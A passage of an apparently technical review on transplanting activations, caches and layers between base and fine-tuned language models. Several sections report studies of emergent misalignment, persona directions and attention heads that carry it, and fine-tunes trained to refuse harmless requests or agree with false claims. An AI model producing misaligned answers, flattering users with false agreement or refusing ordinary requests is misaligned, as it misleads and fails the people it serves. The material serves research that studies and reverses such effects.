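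Todd and colleagues tested whether the better circles produce the better answers by replacing the base model's coordinates on the circles they had trained, 14 numbers per state, with those of a fine-tune. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, a recovery score of about 0.03, and replacing a random set of directions of the same size did no better. But when they copied the fine-tune's activations along the 16 directions where the two models differed most, the base model gained most of the fine-tune's improvement.

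Incompatible later layers can't explain the failure for the second adapter. Its training signal came from layer 18, so training could not have changed any layer after that. The base model's later layers were therefore the same as the fine-tune's and could use the same information. This makes the null result strong evidence that the sharper circles are not sufficient by themselves. They may still help when combined with something else that changed, since training the circles did improve the answers.

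The successful patch used almost the same number of directions as the failed one, so that number doesn't explain the difference either. Todd and colleagues also don't describe choosing the 16 directions for their effect on the answers, a practice that can inflate the results of distributed alignment search. But the patch still imports the outcome of all the donor's earlier computation. It shows that most of the improvement passes through a few directions, but not what they represent or which weights produced them.

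### Early weights, later tokens

Transplanting weights and transplanting activations can also locate the same failure in different parts of a model. In *Represented but misread*, whole-layer grafts traced the loss of accuracy on German human-or-AI authorship judgments to weights in the early layers. Activation patches traced it to activations from the middle layers onward, at the tokens after the text, such as those of the question.

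In one of the two models, the states over the text also contributed before the middle layers. Some of the swaps described earlier moved the recipient past the donor's own score. Swapping the states after the text can therefore show that those states are enough to change the judgment, but the size of the change doesn't measure their share of the fine-tune's effect.

"Early layers" and "later tokens" can both be correct answers, because a layer's weights run at every token. Fine-tuned early layers may process the question differently, or take different information from the text at the question's tokens. Dynamic weight grafting could test this by using the fine-tuned early layers only at the tokens after the text.

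The depth of an activation patch matters too. In another task, several base models were poor at judging whether negated statements were true, and fine-tuning fixed this. By the middle layers, the fix was in the activations at tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, activations at the statement's own tokens also contributed in all four models where the study traced the effect, strongly in one. A researcher who patched the statement's tokens only from the middle layers onward could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had not changed how the models processed the statement, because the relevant information may already have moved to later tokens.

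The table sets out what each method can establish when it succeeds, and what it leaves open.

| Method | What a success establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patch of one component | The donor's output at that point is enough to change the recipient's behaviour | Whether the component produced the signal or relayed it |
| Activation patch of all states at chosen tokens | Information sufficient for the change is present at those tokens by that layer | Which weights put it there, and how much of the recipient's own information the patch deleted |
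| Activation patch of chosen directions | Copying those directions is enough to change the behaviour | What the directions represent, and whether other directions would work as well |
| Weight graft of one component | The component's new weights change the behaviour when they run on the recipient's own states | How much the rest of the recipient contributes, and, after a failure, whether the component lacked its input |
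| Dynamic weight graft | New weights at those tokens are enough, given the base weights elsewhere | Which weights at those tokens matter, unless the researcher also grafts them separately |
| Restoration of an anchor direction | The component moves one internal state towards the fine-tune's | Whether the behaviour returns, until someone tests the recipient's answers |

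## When a small transplant works, could the recipient already do it?

In the word-counting example, a trigger and a self-contained mechanism had identical scores. But some real transplants are too small to contain everything the behaviour needs. If adding one vector makes a model write paragraphs of harmful advice, the recipient must supply most of what is needed to write them. That leaves open how much the recipient could do before the transplant.

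### A skill the base model already had

In an early example, the recipient already had a weaker form of the skill. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. Their prompts placed seven objects in seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". The recipient, the base model Llama-7B, named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic scored 82%.

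Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in the base model that were enough to reach its full 66% when they replaced the output of all the other heads with an average. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads scored 73% and 72%, better than the complete base model. Random sets of the same size scored about 0. Some of the 72 heads find the position of the right object in the text, others then pass that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. Each group did the same job in every model.

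They then ran the base model and a model fine-tuned on arithmetic on the same prompt, and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base. Copying the fetching heads' outputs raised the base to the fine-tuned model's level, a recovery score of about 1, while copying those of the heads that pass on the position helped less.

The base model could clearly do the task already, as shown by its own score and the 72 heads that work in all the models. The transplant is weaker evidence because the output of the fetching heads contains the answer. When Prakash and colleagues copied this output from one prompt to another within a single model, the model tended to name the object from the first prompt. So a recipient with no ability to track boxes might have improved too, if its later layers could turn that output into a word. Training also enlarged the circuit.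 The arithmetic models' full circuits had about 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

### Twelve behaviours through stored keys and values

The cache exchanges of Loos and Eberle are a better test of what the recipient can do, because the recipient generates the answer with its own weights. In a transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through the cache of stored keys and values. Suppose the fine-tune processes a question in English and the base model then generates a long answer in German from the fine-tune's cache. The cache may contain a signal to use German, and perhaps a rough plan, but it can hardly contain the whole answer's wording, so the base model must supply the German.

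They trained LoRA fine-tunes for 12 behaviours on each of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then swapped caches between each fine-tune and its base, in both directions. The swap covered the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the whole answer. In the third case, the base still generates each token of the answer, but the fine-tune computes that token's keys and values. Each test used 43 to 150 prompts, with 20 answers per prompt.

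| Behaviours | Base model with the fine-tune's cache | Fine-tune with the base model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Response habits: German, lower case only, refusal of harmless requests, step-by-step reasoning when the prompt asks for just a number | Mostly appear | Mostly disappear |
| Dispositions: misaligned answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and agreement with false claims | Appear to a substantial degree, given at least the whole prompt | Mostly disappear |
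| New skills: data extraction in a house format, parsing into a fixed set of labels, phonetic transcription of Georgian and Hungarian | Do not appear, except for some transcription | Mostly survive, but extraction and parsing suffer when the exchange includes the answer |

As with the earlier swaps, one direction tests whether the cache is sufficient and the other whether it is necessary, which gives four cases:

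| | Fine-tune relies on its own cache | Fine-tune manages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is enough for the base | German, lower case, refusal, misalignment, agreement with false claims, and step-by-step reasoning in Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Cache is not enough | Misalignment in Qwen, if the exchange leaves out the last prompt token | Extraction, parsing and both transcription tasks |

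Some of these placements are approximate. In Qwen2.5, the lower-case behaviour transferred only partially in either direction, reaching about 48% in the base model. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama is a weak example of a behaviour with two sufficient routes, because the base model already did this fairly often.

The earlier medical-advice result on Qwen2.5 belongs in the top left. The base gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time with the fine-tune's cache and 0.0% without it, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tune itself. Since the base's weights generated every word, the base must already have been able to write such answers.

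Loos and Eberle also note that, without a transplant, an explicit request in the prompt can produce all four response habits about as well as fine-tuning does, which suggests that the base model already has them. By contrast, the data-extraction task uses field names and codes that appear only in the training data, and the parsing task uses 117 intents and 77 slot labels that the model also has to learn from that data. A trigger couldn't activate this knowledge in the base model because the base model doesn't have it.

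A cache can carry a skill. Other researchers have trained caches specifically to carry reasoning skills and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning. The failures here are evidence only about what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache.

The reverse exchange also disrupted the recipient's text generation. When the parsing fine-tunes used the base model's cache for both prompt and answer, 17% of answers in Qwen2.5, 34% in Llama and 41% in Qwen3.5 got stuck repeating labels or brackets, which explains part of the drop in parsing scores. Such loops were rare elsewhere, and answers stayed coherent in the tasks where a judge model rated them.

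### A few influential tokens

To find out which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle exchanged the cache one token at a time and measured how close the recipient's next-token probabilities were to each of the two original models:

s = D_B / (D_B + D_F)

D_B is the recipient's KL divergence from the base and D_F is its KL divergence from the fine-tune, so s is 0 when the recipient matches the base and 1 when it matches the fine-tune.

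The score s moved in jumps. In Qwen2.5, several behaviours shifted towards the fine-tune during the system prompt, including at the tokens of the name "Qwen". The user's question usually added little. The chat-template tokens that separate the question from the answer added another shift, which was large for the dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests. For its habits and dispositions, s was still between 0.02 and 0.17 at the end of the question, so almost the whole shift came from the few template tokens that followed.

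These tokens were identical in every training example, which may make them a convenient place for fine-tuning to store a change that should affect every answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, independently propose that template tokens carry a fine-tuned behaviour over to unrelated questions. Loos and Eberle report that the same team also restored alignment in misaligned fine-tunes by substituting the base model's cache for everything before the question.

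A short calculation shows why such tokens suit a trigger. Suppose the key and value of one template token change and everything else in the layer stays the same. For a given query, the attention output becomes

(1 − a) × (average over the other tokens) + a × (new value)

where a is the share of attention that the changed token receives. The weights of the other tokens keep the same proportions to one another. So the new value can push every answer in one direction, but within that layer it can't make the model attend to a different word of the question. Theoretical work that Loos and Eberle cite draws the same conclusion about learned prefixes, which can call up existing skills but struggle to teach tasks that need new patterns of attention. The limit is not absolute, since a push in one layer changes the queries in the next.

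The score s is less direct evidence than the models' written answers. A recipient whose divergence from both models is 0.1 scores 0.5, and so does one whose divergence from both is 5, although the second resembles neither model. Loos and Eberle acknowledge this problem. The curves still mostly agree with the written answers.

### Stronger training changes the result

These experiments all used LoRA at one fairly low learning rate. At higher rates, the fine-tune relied less on its cache. In the German task on Qwen2.5, a LoRA fine-tune lost the behaviour entirely when it was given the base model's cache for all but the last prompt token. With a learning rate ten times higher, it still answered in German 64% of the time after the same replacement. Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher. In these cases, the cache and the weights that generate the answer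 are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

At the highest rate tested for full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model answered in German at least 97% of the time, but its cache made the base model do so only 21% of the time. The same base model had written German under the other caches, so a missing ability can't explain the drop. Since a transfer can fail even when the base has the ability, the new skills' failure to transfer doesn't by itself show that the base lacked them. The unfamiliar labels and codes those skills used are better evidence that it did.

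Misalignment also transferred less easily after full fine-tuning. When the base model was given the fine-tuned models' cache of the prompt, at most 1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 5% to 8% of the fine-tuned models' own answers.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The medical, financial and sports fine-tunes above show the same effect.

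Emergent misalignment is a natural place to look for fine-tuning that activates an ability the model already has, because the training examples don't teach the later behaviour. A few thousand programs with security holes don't show a model how to answer a question about treating other people, for example. Wang and colleagues compared internal features before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to a "misaligned persona", a kind of character the model can write as. The feature they call the toxic persona controlled the effect most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. This easy reversal fits the idea that the first fine-tuning activated something already in the model, although a shallow new mechanism might be just as easy to remove.

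Experiments without fine-tuning strengthen the case. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that putting 16 narrow examples in the prompt produced broadly misaligned answers 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Two examples were sometimes enough. No weights changed, so these models could already write such answers.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) also offer some evidence about why narrow training would bring out such broad misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, they found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the training domain, but that general misalignment reaches a lower training loss and has more influence on the model's output when the text resembles pretraining data.

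### Transplanting a persona direction

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested whether one direction is enough to transfer misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and asked it eight questions unrelated to code. The direction is the average activation on its misaligned answers minus the average on its aligned ones. They added this direction to a model that shared only pretraining with the donor. For instance, when the donor came from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, the recipient was the base model. The table gives the number of misaligned answers out of 2,000.

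| Added to the recipient | Base model | Model fine-tuned on secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Persona direction | 71 | 67 |
| Random direction of equal size | 18 | 1 |
| Nothing | 11 | 3 |

In a separate comparison across three training seeds, the persona direction produced 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of equal size. The difference is small, but it is unlikely to come from general disruption, because in the main runs the misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions and a direction for positive or negative sentiment produced only 0.38%. The exact rate depends on the strength Drake and Eberstadt used, which they chose because misalignment had risen and the answers were still mostly coherent.

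The direction is a list of 5,120 numbers, and the same list is used for every question, so it can't hold eight sets of answers. The recipient has to supply the language and the knowledge of what a malicious character would say about each subject. It must also represent that character along roughly the same direction as the donor, which shared pretraining makes plausible. Drake and Eberstadt found that activations in the base model already separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. Given one of each, the activations would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the base model could distinguish the two kinds of answer, but not that it could write misaligned ones.

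Whether the recipient also needs instruction tuning is unclear, because the paper's argument conflicts with its results. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the base model represents the persona but can't express it coherently, so the recipient has to be a different model. But the base model was the recipient that gave 71 misaligned answers. It gave misaligned answers again in a later test when Drake and Eberstadt added the direction, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. These results suggest that the recipient doesn't need instruction tuning, and that tuning may hinder the transfer.

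They also left out a fourth training seed because only one of its model's 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned, which was too few to calculate a direction. That model was a donor, so leaving it out doesn't show that some recipients can't respond. But the 2.83% applies only to fine-tunes that became misaligned often enough to provide a direction.

### Three heads that misaligned models share

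Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tune, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's internal state towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three fine-tunes. If five heads were picked at random from the 368 candidates for each fine-tune, the chance of even one head appearing in all three sets would be less than one in a thousand. But the fine-tunes started from the same weights and used nearly the same training settings, so some agreement was to be expected.

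The top five heads matter to the behaviour. Replacing their outputs with those of the base model lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

For the transplant, Haseeb and Tahir took the three shared heads from one fine-tune and put their outputs into another. They didn't let the resulting model write answers. Instead, they gave it a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer to each question and measured its preference, the average log-probability per token of the first minus that of the second. Their recovery score was

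R = (preference with the donor's heads − preference with the base's heads) / (normal preference − preference with the base's heads)

| Donor → recipient | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical → financial | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.81 |
| Medical → sports | 0.83 | 0.57 to 1.08 |
| Sports → financial | 0.98 | 0.79 to 1.18 |
| Financial → sports | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.34 |
| Financial → medical | 1.10 | 0.74 to 1.47 |
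| Sports → medical | 1.19 | 0.78 to 1.67 |

Every recipient here was already misaligned, and it kept all its fine-tuned weights except those in the three heads that were changed. The scores therefore show that the heads of different misaligned models are partly interchangeable, but not that three heads can make an aligned model misaligned.

The quantities behind the scores are also small. Replacing the medical model's three heads with the base's moved its average preference from −0.009 to −0.066, a difference of 0.057, which changes the relative probability of the two answers by about 6% per token. In the other two models the differences were 0.10 and 0.12. The scores come from eight or nine questions, and on one of them, putting in the base's heads made all three models prefer the misaligned answer more, not less. A donor that restored the original heads' effect on that question therefore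 made the recipient less misaligned, but this still counted as recovery. Without that question, the average for financial to medical falls from 1.10 to 0.95.

Haseeb and Tahir put all five of each fine-tune's top heads into the aligned base. This closed about a fifth to a half of the gap along the misalignment direction, depending on the fine-tune. The result is hard to interpret because other studies found a weak link between internal directions and behaviour, and Haseeb and Tahir did not check what the base wrote. If it had begun to give misaligned answers, the case for a trigger in these heads would be much stronger.

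### When is a trigger the cause?

If a transplant only switches on an ability the recipient already had, whether it still counts as the cause of the trained behaviour depends on what we want to explain. Qwen2.5 and its German fine-tune can both write German, so that ability can't explain why only the fine-tune answers English questions in German. The explanation must be something that training changed. If training changed how the model represents a few template tokens, and that change is enough to make it answer in German, then the change caused the difference between the two models.

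The counterargument is that triggers are easy to find. A direct request, a few examples in the prompt, a transplanted cache or an added vector can each call up an ability the recipient already has. The donor may use none of the triggers a researcher tries. Even the right trigger leaves most of the behaviour unexplained, because it doesn't show how the model composes a German sentence or decides what a malicious character would say.

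Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a trigger is a cause of the trained behaviour if fine-tuning created or strengthened the trigger and removing it from the donor eliminates all or much of the behaviour. The German cache meets both conditions for LoRA at the low learning rate. After stronger training, it is at most one of two sufficient causes.

The persona direction meets the condition less clearly. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But that model was trained on bad medical advice, whereas the directions in the main transplants came from training on insecure code. The two directions overlap only partly, and removing the code direction from the medical model did not suppress the behaviour. The medical direction also had only a modest effect in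 the base model, and clearly exceeded the controls only at the highest strength. So the best evidence that a direction is enough to produce the behaviour concerns a different direction from the best evidence that a donor needs one.

A further experiment suggests that training does use the medical direction. On a 7B model, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning on the bad medical advice, then tested the model without the subtraction. Misaligned answers roughly doubled, from 24.2% to 49.7%, while subtracting random directions left them at or below the normal rate. Training probably adjusted the weights to produce more of the direction to compensate, and the surplus remained when the subtraction stopped.

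## When swapped layers bring a skill with them, does the skill lie in those layers?

A single direction is too small to hold a skill such as mathematical reasoning, but a block of whole layers may be large enough. Swapping blocks between related models is an established way to combine skills. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that combines the middle layers of a model fine-tuned on mathematics with the top and bottom layers of one fine-tuned on another language.

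Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, used such swaps to look for the layers responsible for a skill. Their donors were reasoning-trained models, which write out long solutions and check them before answering. The recipients were instruction-tuned models with the same architecture and usually the same base model. In each swap, they copied every parameter in 6 to 9 neighbouring layers from donor to recipient, with no further training.

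### Choosing the layers

Lee and colleagues chose the layers by comparing each donor with its base model. Both models read the same 87 mathematics problems, and the researchers recorded activations at 11 places in every layer. Within each model, they used CKA to measure how similarly every pair of places represented the problems. A method from brain imaging, diffusion-map embedding, then gave each place a coordinate, so that places with similar patterns of similarity ended up close together. After rotating the donor's coordinates to match the base model's, they calculated for each layer

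displacement = |average coordinate in the donor − average coordinate in the base|

They smoothed displacement over three layers and selected the longest run of consecutive layers where it stayed above 70% of its peak. For Llama they raised the threshold to 85%, because 70% would have selected 15 of the 32 layers. Displacement had almost no correlation with how much a layer's weights had changed (median −0.014), so it does not just measure where training changed the weights most.

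The choice of block depends on the problems used to select it. When Lee and colleagues used problems from a harder competition, the AIME, the new block overlapped the original one in only two of the six model sets for the 2024 problems and in none for the 2025 problems. The new blocks were also less useful than the original ones, even on the AIME.

### The gains

The table gives accuracy before and after the graft, averaged over three runs. MATH-87 is the set of 87 problems that Lee and colleagues used to choose the layers, and each AIME has 30 problems. Layer numbers start at 0.

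| Recipient | Layers copied | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 78.9% → 82.8% | 26.7% → 35.8% | 13.1% → 25.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 83.1% → 83.9% | 35.6% → 43.1% | 27.2% → 29.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 86.2% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 47.5% | 31.4% → 35.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 78.2% → 78.9% | 11.9% → 17.5% | 10.0% → 17.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 74.3% → 78.2% | 14.2% → 19.4% | 13.3% → 17.2% |
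| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 41.0% → 47.9% | 5.0% → 3.1% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

The average gains were 3.2 points on MATH-87 (95% interval 0.8 to 5.6), 4.2 on AIME 2024 (1.8 to 6.6) and 5.1 on AIME 2025 (1.2 to 9.1). Llama and Ministral 14B lost accuracy on AIME 2024, by 1.9 and 0.6 points. The intervals cover variation between runs on the same problems, so they don't measure how much the gains would vary with other problems.

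A single run on 413 further problems from the same collection as MATH-87 is a useful check. Five of the six recipients improved, by between 0.7 and about 3.6 points, and Ministral 14B lost 1.0. The average gain was about 1.8 points. The run also included the donors, which gives recovery scores of about 0.2 for both Qwen models and 0.1 for Llama. The Ministral 3B donor was only 2.4 points better than its recipient. The two larger Ministral donors were worse than their recipients, so they had no advantage to recover on these problems, although one of those recipients still improved slightly.

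### The same number of layers elsewhere

Lee and colleagues also grafted equally wide blocks from the same donors at other depths. The chosen block beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of recipient and benchmark. On MATH-87 it led that average by a mean of 6.4 points. Half of this lead was improvement over the untouched recipient, and the other half arose because the other grafts lowered the recipient's score.

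After grafts of the chosen block, recipients still solved 91.9% of the problems they could solve before, compared with 82.2% after grafts of blocks that didn't overlap it. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%.

The study has no second run of the untouched recipient to serve as a baseline for these percentages. The models sample their answers at random, so a problem that a recipient solves nine times in ten would count as lost in one rerun out of ten even without a graft. The 8.1% loss may therefore overstate the damage. The difference between the two kinds of graft is more reliable, because the same randomness affects both.

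A swapped-in block can do badly because the recipient depends heavily on its own layers at that depth, even if the donor's layers there carry plenty of skill. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that certain layers are critical for mathematics in base models and remain so after further training. Removing them lowered accuracy by up to 80%. Any change may also work better when made in the inner layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on school mathematics when only one inner fifth of its layers was trained, compared with 28% when training was spread over all layers.

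A general advantage of middle layers doesn't explain the whole result, though. In the five sets where the chosen block differed from the exact middle of the network, it beat a middle block by 6.8 points on average. This is fairly good evidence that position matters, but it shows only that these layers are a good place for a graft. The rest of the donor may also have the skill.

### Did the recipients reason like their donors?

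A recipient can improve without acquiring the donor's way of solving problems. To measure resemblance, Lee and colleagues gave the models solutions written by the donor and compared their next-token probabilities:

resemblance = 1 − KL(donor ‖ grafted recipient) / KL(donor ‖ untouched recipient)

Both divergences are totals over all scored tokens. The result is 0 if the graft brought the recipient no closer to the donor and 1 if it made the two identical.

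Resemblance to the donor and improvement evidently do not always go together. On resemblance, Qwen 7B scored about 0.70, Qwen 14B 0.35, Llama 0.25 and Ministral 3B 0.14. Ministral 14B scored −0.16 and Ministral 8B between −0.32 and −0.39, meaning that both moved away from their donors. Yet Ministral 8B gained 7.5 points on AIME 2024. Qwen 7B with grafts outside the chosen block scored about 0.43 but solved slightly fewer problems than the untouched model.

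The negative scores may partly reflect an unusual prompt. When the Ministral donors wrote these solutions, the mathematics instruction replaced their usual instruction to think in a separate draft. A second measure, based on the grafted models' own solutions, was positive for every recipient but never above 0.7.

Some recipients also improved on problems that neither original model had solved. On AIME 2024, the Ministral 3B and 8B donors solved none of the 16 problems that their recipients failed, but the grafts raised accuracy on those problems by 4.7 and 5.7 points. Part of that rise would have occurred without a graft, because Lee and colleagues selected the failures using the same answers that served as the baseline. If the rest is real, the donor's layers and the recipient's other layers must together have done something that neither model did alone. In the Qwen and Llama sets, almost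 all the gain was on problems the donor could solve, as one would expect if the graft carried the donor's skill.

If each graft carried its donor's particular strengths, the recipient should gain most on the problems that donor solves most often. Lee and colleagues correlated the recipient's gains with its own donor's success rates, then compared the result with the average correlation for the other five donors. The difference ranged from −0.29 to +0.08, so the recipient's own donor predicted its gains no better than the others did. This test is weak because a problem that is hard for one donor tends to be hard for all of them, and because the two Qwen donors and the Llama donor all learned from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

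The grafts also made solutions longer, so they might only have triggered more of the reasoning the recipients could already do. To test this, Lee and colleagues made five ungrafted recipients continue by adding "Wait" whenever they stopped early. On MATH-87, this did slightly better than the graft in Ministral 8B (85.8% against 84.7%) and Ministral 14B (88.5% against 88.1%). On AIME 2024, Ministral 3B reached at most 29.2% when forced to continue, compared with 38.3% with the graft. Forcing Qwen 14B to continue lowered its score. Length alone therefore doesn't explain most of the AIME gains. A graft could still trigger something more useful than extra length, such as checking each step.

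### When many blocks help

Lee and colleagues improved a recipient model by copying in blocks from different parts of the donor, which should not work if the skill were in one block. They used OLMo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints from its reasoning training. They copied seven-layer blocks from the checkpoint at the end of supervised training into the base model at 13 positions. Ten of the 13 blocks raised accuracy on MATH-87. The block they had identified as the reasoning region, layers 8–14, raised it by 8.0 points, but layers 22–28, which share no layer with it, raised it by 11.5. The two earliest blocks and the last one lowered accuracy.

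The recipient here was a base model that got only 40% right, and some grafts may have raised its score merely by helping it finish its answers properly. The untouched model also varied between runs, solving 30, 39 and 35 of the 87 problems, so the order of the two best blocks is uncertain. Noise is a less plausible explanation for all ten improvements.

The donor's later progress also didn't show up in the grafts. After step 12,000, the displacement in layers 8–14 no longer grew, but the donor's score on AIME 2024 rose from 63 to 85 correct answers out of 120. A graft from step 20,000 raised the recipient's MATH-87 accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 8.0 for one from the end of training. Either the later progress lies partly outside these layers, or they had come to depend on the donor's other layers, which the base model lacks.

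Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, make a stronger claim for localization than their data support. They divided vision-language models into early, middle and late thirds, and built hybrids by combining thirds from before and after reinforcement learning (RL). Hybrids with the RL-trained model's middle and late thirds improved by 1 to 5 points on reasoning, and on linking images to reasoning, in all three training recipes. But hybrids with its early and middle thirds did about as well, gaining 0 to 8 points. In one recipe, swapping in only the early third raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, while the full RL-trained model scored 62.

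Li and colleagues also repeated the training with one third of the layers frozen. With the late third frozen, the model's reasoning score still rose from 26 to 34, the same as after normal training. This result counts against their conclusion that the late layers are necessary.

### The medical exchange

Lee and colleagues swapped the same layers in both directions for one model, UltraMedical, which is a medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose layers 13–18 by the same method, this time using medical questions. They then tested the two original models and the two hybrids on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams.

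| Model | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|
| UltraMedical, intact | 72.98% |
| UltraMedical with its parent's layers 13–18 | 73.84% |
| Parent with UltraMedical's layers 13–18 | 69.60% |
| Parent, intact | 63.16% |

The medical layers raised the parent's accuracy by 6.4 points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.2), a recovery score of 0.66. Replacing them in UltraMedical raised its accuracy by 0.9 points (interval −1.3 to 3.0). So losing these layers probably lowers UltraMedical's accuracy by no more than 1.3 points, about a fifth of what they add to the parent. The interaction C from the four-cell test is −0.9 − 6.4 = −7.3 points, negative as it was for the redundant word counter.

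So UltraMedical's advantage can't lie only in layers 13–18, because replacing them would then have removed it. These layers can also help without the other medical layers, as they did in the parent.

A skill can also be redundant when several blocks each contribute part of it. Suppose each of five blocks adds 2 units of medical signal, and accuracy stops rising at 3 units. Moving one block into the parent closes two-thirds of the gap, while removing one from the medical model leaves 8 units, so accuracy stays the same. A skill spread through the whole network could therefore produce these scores. If so, other medical blocks should help the parent too, but Lee and colleagues did not test this because they moved medical weights only at layers 13–18.

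Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, found the same pattern in CLIP and tested more than one part of the model. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image network to recognize patterns in financial charts, which raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. They then either undid the changes to one kind of weight or kept only those changes.

| Changes from fine-tuning | Accuracy lost when undone | Recovery score when kept alone |
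|---|---|---|
| Attention value and output weights | 0.0 points | 0.81 |
| MLP weights | 1.4 points | 0.99 |

The recovery scores add up to 1.8, so the two sets of changes must overlap in what they achieve. The attention changes reduced the loss more than any of ten random sets of changes of equal size, so size alone doesn't explain their effect. But the overlap varied by task. On photographs of aircraft, undoing the attention changes lowered performance by 6.1 points, and undoing the MLP changes lowered it by 12.7.

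Accuracy can also fail to show that a model has got worse. In all five of their experiments, undoing the attention changes reduced the model's margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of its closest rival. UltraMedical's margin may likewise have shrunk without changing which answers it chose.

The medical exchange doesn't rule out a trigger either. The parent may already contain much of the medical knowledge, and the grafted layers may only help it use that knowledge. Or they may only help it state a clear choice, which would raise its score because an answer without one counted as wrong.

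### The modular view

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, interpret their transplants as evidence that skills are localized. They moved individual weight matrices, which they call modules, between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini and between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. They ranked the modules by how much the average size of their outputs differed between the two models, then copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 from the better model into the weaker one. They tested the models on 50 mathematics problems, with five limits on answer length. The table shows how many answers were correct with the best number of modules.

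| Answer limit (tokens) | Phi: recipient, donor | Phi after transplant (modules) | Gemma: recipient, donor | Gemma after transplant (modules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3, 4 | 6 (16) | 3, 5 | 5 (128) |
| 64 | 8, 10 | 10 (16) | 4, 4 | 4 (32) |
| 128 | 8, 15 | 13 (64) | 3, 11 | 5 (64) |
| 256 | 17, 17 | 18 (8) | 3, 18 | 6 (64) |
| 512 | 18, 20 | 20 (8) | 3, 15 | 7 (64) |

Their argument is somewhat persuasive. The transplants involved no training, so no adapter could have learned the task, and in the Phi models, copying 8 or 16 modules was sometimes enough to match the donor. Copying more modules often did worse than copying an intermediate number, which they interpret as evidence that particular modules matter. They conclude that the relevant computation is "concentrated in a sparse subset of internal modules".

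The numbers are too small to support this claim. The recovery score of 3 for Phi at 32 tokens comes from a gain of three answers and a gap of one. Yoon and colleagues chose the best of five transplants using the same 50 problems on which they report results. If each transplant changed the number of correct answers at random, with a standard deviation of two, the best of five would gain about 2.3 on average. Most gains in the table are three or fewer. The larger ones, such as five answers for Phi at 128 tokens, may be real, but they came from transplants of 64 modules, half of the 128 such matrices in Phi-3-mini and too many to call sparse.

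Yoon and colleagues ran none of the comparisons that complicate the interpretation of the reasoning-layer grafts. They didn't copy an equal number of other modules, put the recipient's modules into the donor, or count how many solved problems the recipient kept. They say that the transplants moved the recipient's responses towards the donor's, but they measured only accuracy, which can rise without the responses becoming more alike. They attribute the score above 1 to an interaction between the new modules and the rest of the recipient. If they are right, part of the improvement depends on the recipient, which counts against the modular view. An easy first test would be to copy 16 random modules between the Phi models and score both kinds of transplant on the 450 problems that Yoon and colleagues left out.

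## Which controls tell a localized mechanism from support spread through the recipient?

The recovery score doesn't show whether the chosen modules helped the Phi recipient more than sixteen random ones would have. Most controls for a successful transfer address this kind of problem by testing whether the component's content matters. It is harder to find out how much the recipient contributes, because a base model and its fine-tune share so many abilities.

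### Random changes of the same size

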